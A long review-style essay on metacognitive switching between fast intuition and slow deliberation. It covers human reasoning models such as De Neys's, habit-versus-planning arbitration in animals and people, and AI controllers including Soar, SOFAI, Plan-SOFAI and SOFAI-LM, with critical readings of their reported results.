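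People chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, where it was best, but for only 30% of the long, nearly sorted lists and 27% of the short, nearly sorted ones. 83% of people chose merge sort more often where it was better, compared with 70.5% of simulated people in the model. Older models that learn only which method works best on average could not explain this, because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists. The result is good evidence that people use the features of each problem, but weaker evidence that they predict times and rewards, since they could have worked out a simple rule such as "use merge sort if the list is long and backwards".

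Two further experiments tested whether people learn how much to think. In the first, people chose between gambles when looking into the options was a waste of time. The share of gambles they looked into fell from 37% to 19%, and they won more points per second. Boredom might explain the drop, so the second experiment tested whether people would learn to think more. Plenty of points were on offer at first, but later people could win points only by choosing carefully on small gambles. The share of small gambles they looked into then rose from 49% to 59%.

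A learner also has to try methods that don't yet look best. Lieder and Griffiths had their model estimate each strategy's value by drawing at random from a plausible range, so it sometimes picks a strategy it has little data on. When they removed this feature from a simulation of children learning to add, the model never adopted the efficient method of counting on from the larger number. Likewise, a machine that never calls its solver will never learn that the solver is better.

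Learning to choose computations can be worthwhile for machines too. In the published version of *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) trained a program to do this and found its choices, including when to stop, near-optimal on three kinds of problem. In a simulated emergency, the program was still useful after they counted the time it spent choosing.

In Lieder and Griffiths's model, the controller learns its weights, but the method that updates them and the rule that picks the highest value are fixed. The regress stops there because nothing deliberates about whether to use them. The researchers also chose the features, such as the length of a list and how nearly sorted it is. Such features are easy to name for sorting, but nobody has a list of the features that show how much thought an arbitrary question to a language model needs. Lieder and Griffiths suggest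 that a network with more layers could learn the features along with the weights.

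## How people switch from intuition to deliberation

In Lieder and Griffiths's sorting experiment, people knew two methods and chose one before they started. In ordinary thinking, an answer often comes to mind before a person has chosen a method, and they then have to decide whether to trust that answer or think further. De Neys, who calls intuition System 1 and deliberation System 2, has proposed a model of how people make this decision.

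Some switches from intuition to deliberation are easy to explain. If no answer comes to mind, a person has to work one out. Feedback can also make people reconsider, as when someone assumes that a new colleague called Sue is a woman and then learns that Sue is a man. It is harder to explain why people sometimes reconsider a plausible answer without any feedback.

### Five explanations that De Neys rejects

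De Neys argues that switching is impossible to explain if only deliberation can produce certain answers. In the bat-and-ball problem, the wrong answer, 10 cents, comes to mind at once, while the correct answer, 5 cents, supposedly takes deliberation. A person needs both answers to notice that they conflict, so the deliberation that the conflict is meant to trigger must already have happened.

The traditional explanation, which Kahneman and Stanovich have both given, is that System 2 monitors the output of System 1 and steps in when the two conflict. But there can be no conflict until System 2 has produced an answer, so it would have to be running before anything had switched it on.

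A popular fix is that System 2 always runs in a low-effort mode and increases its effort when it detects a conflict. De Neys argues that if a little effort is enough to reach 5 cents, nearly everyone should get there, and the theory no longer needs effortful thinking. If it isn't enough, the low-effort mode has nothing to compare with 10 cents and so can't detect a conflict.

This dilemma is less convincing than it looks, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding the right one. Anyone who adds up the prices will see that 10 cents is wrong, even if they don't know the right answer. But something still has to prompt the check, unless people check every answer, which many evidently don't.

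Other theorists have added a third system that automatically compares the answers from the first two, but System 2 still has to produce an answer before the comparison can happen.

Sloman's theory needs no switch, because both systems work on every problem from the start. De Neys objects that running both wastes effort whenever the quick answer is good enough. A person must also either wait for the slow answer, which gives up the advantage of speed, or act without knowing whether the two answers agree. If System 2, the slow system, can switch off when it isn't needed, the theory has to explain what switches it on again.

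The last option is that people never switch by themselves, and deliberate only when nothing comes to mind or someone tells them to. De Neys accepts that this is coherent, and it could explain why so many people answer 10 cents. But it can't explain why some people think of 10 cents and then correct themselves unprompted.

### A threshold inside System 1

De Neys concludes that System 1 has to decide when to switch, and that it must be able to produce the answers that theorists had attributed only to System 2. The two-response experiments suggest that it can often produce them.

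In his model, a problem brings one or more answers to mind, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The strengths come mostly from practice. In the problem with two trays of marbles, the nine red marbles suggest the large tray. Years of fractions at school may have made the better ratio suggest the small tray just as automatically. System 1 continuously calculates an uncertainty,

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

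where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two answers. When U rises above a threshold, deliberation starts. Deliberation changes the strengths, which changes U, and it stops when U falls below the threshold again. With a threshold of 0.6, this could go as follows:

| Situation | Large tray (I₁) | Small tray (I₂) | U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is much stronger | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | No deliberation |
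| The answers are close | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Deliberation starts |
| Deliberation has weakened the second answer | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Deliberation stops |

In the first row, the person picks the wrong tray without further thought. But if the large tray had been the only answer to come to mind, U would have been 0.1 instead of 0.4. The model can therefore explain why people who choose the wrong tray tend to feel less sure than people given a problem without a conflict.

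The person in the last row has deliberated and still picks the wrong tray. De Neys allows for this because people can use deliberation to find reasons for an answer they already favour. They can also use it to suppress an answer or follow a procedure, such as multiplying 220 by 30 in steps. If deliberation had lowered the value for the large tray to 0.1 and left the small tray's at 0.6, U would also have been 0.5, and the person would have stopped with the right answer.

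Deliberation can increase uncertainty too. Suppose the person in the second row looks for a good reason to choose the large tray and finds none, so the strength of that option drops from 0.7 to 0.6. U then rises to 1, and deliberation continues.

When only one answer comes to mind, U is 1 minus its strength, so a weak answer triggers deliberation even without a rival. A switch can therefore happen even when System 1 doesn't produce the right answer. But if the first answer is wrong and strong, which is the case that most interests psychologists, System 1 must also produce a rival answer.

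The formula is provisional. Two answers with strengths of 0.1 give the same U as two with strengths of 0.9, although a conflict between weak intuitions seems to call for little deliberation. De Neys suggests multiplying U by both strengths, which gives 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong one. But the new formula gives 0 when no answer comes to mind, so a completely unfamiliar problem would never trigger deliberation. The model would need a separate rule for that case.

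It also needs more evidence. Nobody has measured the strengths in these examples. De Neys admits there is little direct evidence that practice turns deliberate answers into intuitive ones, although some training studies look promising.

If the model is right, the switch only compares one number with a threshold, and nearly all the learning goes into the strengths that produce that number. The threshold may differ between people and tasks, but the model includes no mechanism for setting it.

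### Feelings, difficulty and other triggers

Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, reply that psychologists already had a theory of switching. In 2009 Thompson proposed that each intuitive answer comes with a feeling of rightness, and people are more likely to think further when this feeling is weak. The feeling depends on how quickly and easily the answer came and whether other answers compete with it. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so the theory doesn't require System 1 to have the correct answer.

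Newman and Thompson add that people can feel sure that something is wrong. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Botswana will still be sure it isn't Edinburgh. De Neys would represent this as an answer with very low strength, which leaves uncertainty (U) high and starts deliberation. That keeps his model simple, but it treats an answer the person firmly rejects like one that has barely come to mind. He says he will change his view if researchers show that separate feelings of rightness and wrongness predict when people think further.

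Kołeczek and Sekerdej (2023), in *Switching between system 1 and system 2*, doubt that 5 cents can be an intuition. Even someone who remembers the puzzle has to calculate again if the numbers change. If the bat and ball cost $2.30 together and the bat costs $2 more than the ball, the ball costs 15 cents, and few people will have practised that version. Kołeczek and Sekerdej suggest that the competing intuition may only be a suspicion that the first answer is wrong, or a sense that the problem calls for algebra. This seems more plausible for arithmetic, and it would still give System 1 a conflict to detect.

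They also propose a more general trigger, disfluency, meaning that thinking doesn't go smoothly. It might explain reports that people reason more carefully when the print is hard to read or when they frown. But the evidence about print has not held up. In 2015 Meyer, Frederick and colleagues combined the best-known experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, and found that hard-to-read print had no effect on how many people solved the problems.

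De Neys objects that disfluency itself needs an explanation. If people find the original marble problem harder than the version with 11 red marbles in the large tray, the likely reason is that the ratio already suggests a different answer. This is a good reply for those two problems, which differ by only two marbles. But a question can also feel difficult because it is long or unfamiliar, and that feeling could be a useful warning even to someone with no idea of the right answer.

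Triggers can also come from outside the problem. The psychologist Daphna Oyserman, who also commented on the model, cites an experiment in which people first rated wedding photographs. Those who saw odd details, such as a cake decorated with cogs, then did better on problems like the bat and ball. This result calls for the same caution as the one about print, but nobody disputes that instructions and feedback can make people think. De Neys agrees that the model must allow for such triggers, which might work by lowering the threshold.

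It is also hard to explain when people stop deliberating. People who have solved the Linda problem often still feel drawn to the wrong answer. Kołeczek and Sekerdej take this to mean that the rejected answer remains strong, in which case U should stay high and the person should keep deliberating. There are also problems that a person cannot solve. De Neys points to a model by the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman in which people settle for less confidence the longer they work. Applied to his own model, this means that a person whose U is stuck at 0.75 would stop once the threshold had risen from 0.6 to 0.8.

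Hayes, Stephens and Dunn, in another reply to De Neys, would drop the distinction between intuition and deliberation. They describe reasoning as collecting evidence for each option until one has enough. People require less evidence under time pressure. On this account there is no second process to switch on, but a person still has to decide when to stop collecting evidence.

The philosopher Keith Frankish thinks System 1 carries out deliberation as well as starting it. A person doing long division writes down the numbers, sees a small problem such as how many sevens there are in 23, answers it from memory, writes down the result and moves on to the next problem. Intuition supplies each step, and words and symbols, on paper or in the head, connect the steps. System 2 would then be a virtual system, something System 1 does rather than a separate part of the mind. De Neys finds the idea interesting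 but doesn't yet see how to test it.

### Habits and plans in rats

These theories are hard to test because researchers can't directly observe how strongly an answer comes to mind. Theories of habit and planning are easier to test because reinforcement learning provides formulas for both. In these formulas, a habit is a stored value for an action, while planning, or model-based control, calculates the value from the action's expected outcomes.

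*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) sets out to explain a series of experiments on rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. Afterward, they let the rat press the lever again but deliver no pellets, so that it can't learn anything new about what pressing leads to. A rat that plans should press less because it no longer wants the pellets, while a rat that acts from habit should keep pressing.

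After moderate training, rats that no longer want the pellets press the lever less. After long training, they press about as often as rats that still want the pellets, which suggests that they are acting from habit. But if rats have two different actions that bring two different foods, they keep planning even after long training. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, prevents the shift to habit. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, makes even moderately trained rats act from habit. Each system can therefore control behavior without the other, and a healthy brain needs some way to choose between them.

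In the planning system, the value of an action a in a situation s is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

where T is the probability that the action leads to the new situation s′, and max Q is the value of the best action available there. Suppose pressing the lever delivers food 90% of the time and the food is worth 1. Pressing is then worth 0.9. If the food becomes worthless, the formula gives 0 straight away. The stored value of the habit stays at 0.9 until the rat has pressed the lever and experienced the result again.

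Daw and colleagues proposed that each system also estimates how uncertain its value is, and that the less uncertain value controls the action. If the variance, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.01 for the habit and 0.02 for the plan, the rat uses the habit's value of 0.9 and works for food it doesn't want. Uncertainty here means not knowing the odds, so a rat that has learned that a lever delivers food exactly half the time isn't uncertain about the lever's value, even though the result of each press is down to chance.

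Their simulations, each averaged over at least 250 runs, reproduced the main pattern. Planning is less uncertain at first because one new experience immediately changes the estimates for every step that leads to it, while stored values update slowly. With long training, the stored values become reliable, but each step of planning still adds some error. Habit therefore takes over lever pressing, which is two steps from the food, but not entering the tray, which is one step away. When there are two actions and two foods, the same amount of experience is divided among them, so planning keeps its advantage.

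The model explains many results with one principle, but it is a simplified account of experiments that researchers had already done. There was also limited evidence about which part of the brain chooses between intuition and deliberation. One candidate was the infralimbic cortex, because damage to it makes overtrained rats plan again.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, point out a practical difficulty similar to the objection to Sloman's theory. Both systems must finish before their results can be compared, so choosing habit saves no time. In their alternative, the uncertainty of the stored values indicates how much planning might improve the choice, and the animal plans only if that improvement is worth more than the time planning takes. Daw and colleagues had suggested a compromise in which an animal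 plans a few steps ahead and uses stored values for the rest.

### How people divide control between habit and planning

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that shows how both habit and planning influence people's choices. A player chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to a different second screen, but sometimes leads to the other one. A choice on the second screen may win a reward. Suppose option A usually leads to the blue screen, but this time it leads to the green one and the player wins. Habit favours choosing A again because A led to a reward, while planning favours B because B usually leads to the green screen, where the player won.

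People's choices reflected both habit and planning. So did activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had expected to reflect habit alone. This is a problem for any theory that puts the two in entirely separate parts of the brain.

In 2014 Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty looked for the process that decides between the planning and habit systems. Their model tracks how reliable each system's recent predictions have been and gives more control to the more reliable one. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (2024), which applies the same approach to obsessive-compulsive disorder, explains that the model estimates each system's uncertainty from its record of errors. The planning system makes an error when an action leads somewhere unexpected, and the habit system makes one when the reward is larger or smaller than expected.

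Lee and colleagues scanned people's brains during such a task. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex tracked how reliable each system was and how the two compared. When planning had more control, these regions were less strongly connected with areas that represent habit values, so the brain may switch to planning by suppressing habit. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020) found overlapping activity when people weighed what they had learned from others against their own experience. These scans show only that activity in these regions accompanies the decision, not that the regions make it.

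Interfering with the brain gives stronger evidence about causes. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) temporarily disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. Disruption on the right side shifted people towards habit. Disruption on the left impaired planning only in people with a low working memory capacity. These results show that planning depends on these areas, but not where the brain decides when to plan, since disrupting that decision could look the same as disrupting planning itself.

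Factors other than reliability also matter. Kool and colleagues (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, tested whether people also consider what planning would gain them. Planning earns hardly any more than habit in the 2011 task, so they built a second task with two starting screens that both give access to the same two destinations. If one destination starts giving larger rewards, a planner can use that knowledge from either screen, while someone relying on habit has to learn it separately for each. Planning therefore earns more in this task.

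On some trials the points counted five times as much. People planned more on these trials in the new task, but not in the original task, where planning brought no advantage. Kool and colleagues conclude that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each system in the task at hand. The result is evidence against a switch that responds only to uncertainty, with a fixed threshold, and against the idea that higher stakes simply make people try harder at everything.

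In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (2019), people planned more as the task became more complex, but went back to habit when it was both complex and uncertain. A simple rule that more uncertainty leads to more deliberation can't explain this. The result makes sense if people stop planning when they expect planning to fail.

Conflict between habit and planning doesn't always lead people to plan more. Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, found that when the two systems disagreed more about the value of the options, people became more cautious but relied less on planning. This shows that people can take longer to decide without planning more. It doesn't refute De Neys, whose model concerns conflict between two intuitions.

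Newer work examines how the brain chooses between other pairs of methods. A person who has pressed a flashing button on the left of a new coffee machine could learn either to press the left button or to press whichever button flashes. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (2025) compared these two ways of learning in monkeys with and without brain damage. The results suggest that the two compete, that their reliability guides the choice between them, and that the amygdala affects the balance. Neither method is slow or deliberate, so the brain seems to face this kind of choice even when deliberation is not one of the options.

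### The expected value of control

The theory of the expected value of control treats mental effort as an investment. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019), it aims to explain whether, where and how much people exert control over what they would otherwise do automatically. The brain's choice has two parts, which *Understanding cingulotomy’s therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models* describes as the identity of the control signal (what to concentrate on) and its intensity (how hard). In simple form,

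expected value of control = Σ (probability of each outcome × its value) − cost of the effort

This is close to Russell and Wefald's value of computation, with the benefit weighed mainly against mental effort. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the word RED in blue ink and have to name the ink's colour. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents, and concentrating raises the chance of one from 70% to 90%. Concentrating is then worth 2 cents, and people should do it if avoiding the effort is worth less than that to them.

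The example depends on effort making a difference. The two studies in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* (2021) varied the size of the reward and how much it depended on performance. People did best when they expected a large reward and believed their effort would help them get it. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (2025) notes that rewards for good performance tend to make people faster, while penalties for mistakes tend to make them slower and more accurate. A single switch between fast and slow thinking would not capture this, because people also adjust how they carry out the same task.

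The theory holds that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, estimates whether control is worthwhile. This region becomes active when a habit conflicts with what a task requires. Its role remains contested because learning and surprise may explain some of the same activity.

Some of the evidence for control has also turned out to be weak. Vassena and colleagues proposed that people settle for less evidence when two options are close in value. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) argues that this apparent control came from fitting the wrong model to the data. An earlier version, *Phantom controllers*, adds that the proposed mechanism requires the values of the options in advance, although the purpose of the decision is to find them. The mechanism also implies that people choose faster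 when a choice is hard, but in nearly all experiments they choose more slowly.

De Neys found the same mistake in theories of reasoning. *Phantom controllers* suggests that a workable controller could use signals that arise during the decision, such as uncertainty or conflict, or averages from earlier experience, such as how much reward the situation usually brings.

### From people to machine controllers

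Neither a person nor a machine can use the result of a slow method to decide whether to run it, because the result doesn't exist until the method has run. A warehouse robot that ran A* on every route to find out whether it needed A* would save no computation. It has to rely on a quicker test, such as a collision check.

Other parts of the argument depend on the limits of brains. De Neys rejects the idea that both systems always run, partly because constantly wasting effort would put an animal at a disadvantage. But a company with spare processors might run a network and a solver side by side and use the first answer that passes a check. Machines can also use a checker to test every answer, so they need a feeling of rightness less.

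The studies offer some support for a simple switching rule with learned inputs. In De Neys's model, experience changes the strengths of the answers but not how they are compared. Daw and colleagues' model always uses the less uncertain estimate, however much the estimates change. But people also respond to the stakes and to whether effort will help, so a machine that copied them would need more than a fixed confidence threshold. None of these studies compared a fixed rule with a learned controller while keeping the methods they switch between the same, and people's way of switching may not be the best one for a computer.

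The experiments don't show that a machine needs a symbolic part, because they compare stored values with values worked out on the spot, not neural networks with symbolic rules. A computer can store habits in an ordinary table and plan with a neural network.

The overtrained rats are perhaps the most useful warning for an engineer. Their habit had long been reliable, and it kept controlling their behavior after the food lost its value, even though they could have planned instead. A controller that relies on a network's record on familiar mazes makes the same mistake when it is given an empty grid.

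## Switching by a fixed rule

One simple fixed rule is to start deliberating when the usual method gets stuck. Soar, which stores skills as if-then rules, has worked this way since the early 1980s. It is a cognitive architecture, a general framework for building AI programs with abilities modelled on human ones.

### Soar's impasses

Suppose a Soar program has to build a tower from blocks on a table. Some rules propose moves. Others create preferences about those moves, for example by rejecting any that takes a block off the finished part of the tower. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a fixed procedure that then combines these preferences. If they single out one move, Soar makes it straight away; otherwise it reaches an impasse.

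An impasse can also arise when no rule proposes anything, or when Soar has chosen a step but can't carry it out immediately. In each case Soar opens a substate, a separate workspace whose goal is to resolve the impasse. There the program might simulate each move and compare the results. It uses the same kinds of rules there as everywhere else, so it can get stuck again and open another substate inside the first. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes the substate as an entry point for metacognition, because the substate contains a description of why the program got stuck.

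When the substate produces an answer, Soar turns it into a new rule, a process called chunking. As *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains, the new rule's conditions come from the facts the answer depended on. The next time those facts hold, the rule applies and there is no impasse. So the switching rule never changes, but the program deliberates less as it gains experience.

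This rule needs no confidence score or threshold. Similarly, AlphaGeometry calls its language model when its deduction engine runs out of deductions. But an impasse only reveals missing or conflicting knowledge, so if Soar's rules all favour the same wrong move, Soar will make that move without deliberating. Soar can also raise false alarms, such as when it treats a robot that is still driving across a room as unable to carry out its chosen step. The right response in that case is usually to wait.

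Both the quick and the deliberate methods in this example are symbolic. *CogRec* (2025) adds a neural network to Soar in a system that recommends products. When the rules reach an impasse, the system asks a language model for advice and stores the answer as a permanent rule. The symbolic rules are therefore the fast method and the network is the slow one, the reverse of the usual pairing. Wrong advice could persist, because the new rule will prevent the impasse that would have led the system to ask again.

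### Planners that call learned skills

Some robots combine a symbolic planner with skills learned by neural networks. To fetch a cup from a closed cupboard, the planner might choose the steps "open the door", "grasp the cup" and "bring it to the table". The planner has only a short description of when the robot can use each skill and what the skill should achieve. Each skill's network turns camera images into movements. When the skill ends, a test checks the result, such as whether the gripper is holding something. If the test fails, the robot follows a fixed rule to try again or make a new plan.

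The controller in this design decides when a skill can start and whether it has worked. It doesn't have to choose the better method for a given problem, because the two methods do different jobs. In Laird's example of a starting condition, a robot should drive towards an object only if it can see the object, is lined up with it, is not yet close enough to pick it up and has a clear path. Such rules are easy to check, but they depend on the robot's perception. For example, a gripper that has closed on the cupboard's shelf may pass the test for holding a cup.

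### SOFAI's two checks

SOFAI ("Slow and Fast AI") must choose between methods for the same problem. Researchers at IBM and several universities based it on Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which a fast solver always answers first, using past experience, and reports its confidence. A separate controller then either keeps that answer or calls a slow solver, which reasons about the problem.

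The controller has two checks, so that easy decisions take little computation. The first is a quick check of whether there is enough time and memory to continue, and whether the fast solver's confidence is high enough for what is at stake. If the fast solver's answer doesn't pass, the second check estimates how much better the slow solver would do and compares this with the resources needed to run it. This is a practical version of Russell and Wefald's value of computation. The estimates come from records of the solvers' past performance, and the 2021 design assumes that the system has already encountered exactly the same problem often enough.

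The researchers' main test was finding a route across a grid. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) uses a nine-by-nine grid. Some cells, colours and directions of movement are off limits, but the system isn't told which. Each move subtracts 4 points, breaking one of these constraints subtracts 50, and reaching the goal adds 10. One move in ten goes wrong and may end in a different cell from the one intended. The controller chooses a solver for every move.

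This example of such a decision uses invented numbers and the version of the rule that Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues published in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025). The system has made three moves and broken one constraint, so its total is −62. The fast solver proposes a move to the right with confidence 0.7, but only 60% of its past moves have respected the constraints. The controller takes the lower figure, 0.6, as its trust in the solver. The designer has set the risk aversion, which represents the stakes, to 0.5. Trust exceeds risk aversion, so the move passes this part of the first check.

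The first check also compares the route's total so far with the average for routes that reach this cell, which is −40. This route's total is −62, which is worse than average, so the controller moves on to the second check. If the system had broken no constraints, its total would have been −12 and it would have made the fast solver's move immediately.

For the second check, suppose the slow solver usually takes 20 milliseconds and there are 100 left for the route. It would use 20/100 = 0.2 of the remaining time. From its records, the controller estimates that the slow solver would improve the result by 0.3, on a scale that makes gains comparable with the fraction of time used. Since 0.3 is more than 0.2, the slow solver chooses the move. With only 40 milliseconds left, the fraction would be 0.5 and the system would keep the fast solver's move. If the slow solver needed more time than was left,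 the controller would rule it out. Occasionally the controller skips the comparison and picks a solver at random, which keeps its records on both up to date.

One number in this rule changes with experience. From time to time, the system simulates how some recent routes would have gone with the slow solver. If they would have gone better, the controller subtracts a correction from the slow solver's cost. With a correction of 0.25, the cost of 0.5 would fall to 0.25, and the slow solver would run after all. So SOFAI's rule is not completely fixed, although its designers chose its form and thresholds.

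### Results on the grids

The 2025 experiment used ten random grids, with 500 routes on each. The researchers tested several versions of the fast solver, including one that always makes the move that looks best and one that moves at random a quarter of the time.

| | Fast solver alone | Slow solver alone | SOFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast solver never moves at random** | | | |
| Average points | −622 | −208 | −156 |
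| Average time (milliseconds) | 26 | 236 | 100 |
| Average number of moves | 21.6 | 11.5 | 16.3 |
| **Fast solver moves at random 25% of the time** | | | |
| Average points | −453 | −208 | −122 |
| Average time (milliseconds) | 1.3 | 236 | 70 |
| Average number of moves | 12.2 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

Some randomness helps because a solver that always repeats its best-looking move can get trapped in a loop. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) report the results without randomness. In their figures, the fast solver took less time than SOFAI and the slow solver found shorter routes, which contradicts their claim that SOFAI beat both solvers on every measure.

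It is also unclear whether SOFAI finds better routes. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues report a second set of runs, on a newer computer, with 60 combinations of settings for SOFAI. The slow solver alone scored higher than SOFAI in 59 of them. With four forbidden directions, as in the first experiment, the slow solver averaged −158 and SOFAI's best result was −196. SOFAI was still much faster in that case, at 34 milliseconds against 101. The time saving seems real, but it may come with worse routes.

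The 2022 experiment also compared SOFAI with two ordinary reinforcement learning programs that did no switching. Ganapini and colleagues describe the programs' results as comparable with SOFAI's. The experiments also provide little evidence about combining neural networks with symbolic rules, because the fast solver looks up stored results and the slow one weighs learned values in a model of human choice that its inventors called connectionist.

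SOFAI came to rely on the fast solver over time. In the 2022 experiment, it used the slow solver for most moves at first, but after about 450 routes it used the fast one more. In 2025, with no randomness in the fast solver, this shift took about 150 routes. When the fast solver moved entirely at random, SOFAI kept using mostly the slow one, so the controller did respond to how good the fast solver was.

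The fast solver improved because it could learn from the slow solver's moves, much as chunking lets Soar reuse the results of deliberation. But the designers had partly built in the shift to fast moves. Under the 2022 rule, every fast move had to go through the second check until the system had made more than 200 moves from its current cell.

### Results on planning problems

Plan-SOFAI applies the same design to planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a set of goals. In *Fast and Slow Planning*, Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023) used the symbolic planner Fast Downward as the slow solver. One of their fast solvers was Plansformer, a language model trained on planning problems. Another found the most similar problem in memory and reused its plan.

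Plan-SOFAI first multiplies the fast solver's confidence by its average success on similar problems. If the result is at least 0.6, a program tests the plan. For example, a solver with a confidence of 0.9 passes this first check if its average success is 0.8 (0.72), but not if it is 0.6 (0.54). By default, the system accepts a plan that achieves half the goals.

On 700 block-stacking problems with a limit of 60 seconds each, Fast Downward alone solved 586. Plan-SOFAI, with access to both Plansformer and stored plans, solved 671, or 14.5% more (the paper states 19%). Plan-SOFAI averaged 18.5 seconds, compared with 12.3 for Fast Downward. Plans that achieved only some of the goals also counted as solved, and Fast Downward never returned such plans.

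The gain was larger on 240 problems about what several agents know, such as who knows whether a coin in a box lies heads up. A specialised planner alone solved 149, while Plan-SOFAI solved 222 in about a third of the time. But a version of Plan-SOFAI that picked a stored plan at random solved 181, so nearly half of the improvement did not depend on finding similar problems.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* reports a stricter test, in which only plans that achieved every goal counted. It covered six kinds of problem, with 100 examples of each, and added a second symbolic planner, LPG:

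| System | Average time | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 2.21 s | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Fast Downward alone | 17.07 s | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward | 8.72 s | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| LPG alone | 0.66 s | 100% | 45.5% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.44 s | 100% | 76.2% |

In this test SOFAI never needed its second check. Like the first version of the warehouse robot, it tried the network, tested the plan, and called the planner if the plan failed and there was time. Adding Plansformer to Fast Downward clearly helped. LPG alone already solved every problem in less time than Plansformer took to make its first attempt, but adding Plansformer made the plans shorter.

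The "slow" planner, Fast Downward, was often faster than the "fast" neural network, Plansformer. On four of the six kinds of problem, Fast Downward found a correct plan every time in about a tenth of a second, while Plansformer took about two seconds. Always starting with the network wasted those two seconds. The network was useful on the other two kinds, where Fast Downward often ran out of time.

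### SOFAI-LM: a language model with a checker

In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) replaced the confidence score with a checker. In their SOFAI-LM system, a small language model answers first. If the answer is wrong, the checker reports the errors and the model tries again. The system calls a reasoning model after a set number of tries, or if the answers stop improving.

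One of their tests was graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points share a colour. In their worked example, the language model gives points h, i and j the same colour although all three are connected. The checker lists these conflicts and adds a small solved example, which happens to be a correct colouring of h, i and j.

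SOFAI-LM solved 42% of the solvable 25-point problems, while the reasoning model alone solved 2%. In the other test, which was debugging, SOFAI-LM fixed 70% of the Python programs and 73% of the C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40% for the reasoning model alone. Both models were small and are now out of date.

Both solvers are neural networks, so these results are not evidence for pairing a neural solver with a symbolic one. The symbolic parts are the checker and whatever program supplies the solved examples. An ordinary graph-colouring program would solve problems of this size in a fraction of a second.

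The comparison also favours SOFAI-LM. Its language model could make up to 15 attempts and got a report on its mistakes after each one, while the reasoning model got no reports. A fairer test would give the reasoning model the same feedback. The large differences show that feedback from a checker helps, but not that a language model with a fallback is better than a reasoning model.

Switching probably contributed very little to the graph-colouring result. The fallback worked best there when the reasoning model received only the original problem. With that same input, the reasoning model solved 2% when working alone, so the fallback probably accounts for no more than about two of the 42 points. Switching may have helped more with the bugs, where the reasoning model did better if it could see the earlier attempts.

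Khandelwal and colleagues are inconsistent about time. In the abstract, they say that the language model with feedback often matched or beat the reasoning model in "considerably less time". In the main text, they describe the reasoning model as "faster on average", but say in the next sentence that the language model used "much less time". The results in the figure descriptions are mixed. When the Granite model played both roles, its reasoning version was faster on graphs with 5 to 15 points and slower on larger ones. A reasoning model from the Qwen family was faster than the language model with feedback, but solved far fewer problems. They report that the complete system saved time on larger graphs and on the bugs. SOFAI-LM can therefore save time on hard problems, but not in general.

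### For and against fixed rules

People can read a fixed rule, predict what it will do, and change it with predictable results. When Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues raised SOFAI's risk aversion from 0 to 1, it used the slow solver for 34% of moves instead of 22%, and broke 0.94 constraints per route instead of 1.75. A designer who wants only complete plans from Plan-SOFAI can change the required share of goals from one half to 1. If the program that tests the plans is correct, no incomplete plan will then get through, however badly the solvers do, which is a guarantee that confidence scores can't give.

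Readable rules also make mistakes easier to find, and SOFAI's printed rule appears to contain one. The first check fails a route if its total is below 0.95 times the average, which Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues describe as a tolerance for routes slightly worse than average. Because the totals are negative, the rule fails even an average route. If the average is −40, for example, the cut-off is −38. Lowering 0.95 to 0.5 would move the cut-off to −20 and should send more moves to the second check. In their results, however, this change led to fewer calls to the slow solver, so the program they ran probably differs from the rule they printed.

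Anyone can find this mistake with a few lines of arithmetic, whereas a similar one in the weights of a neural controller could be very hard to find. But the rule was still published with the mistake in it, so people don't necessarily check a rule just because they can read it.

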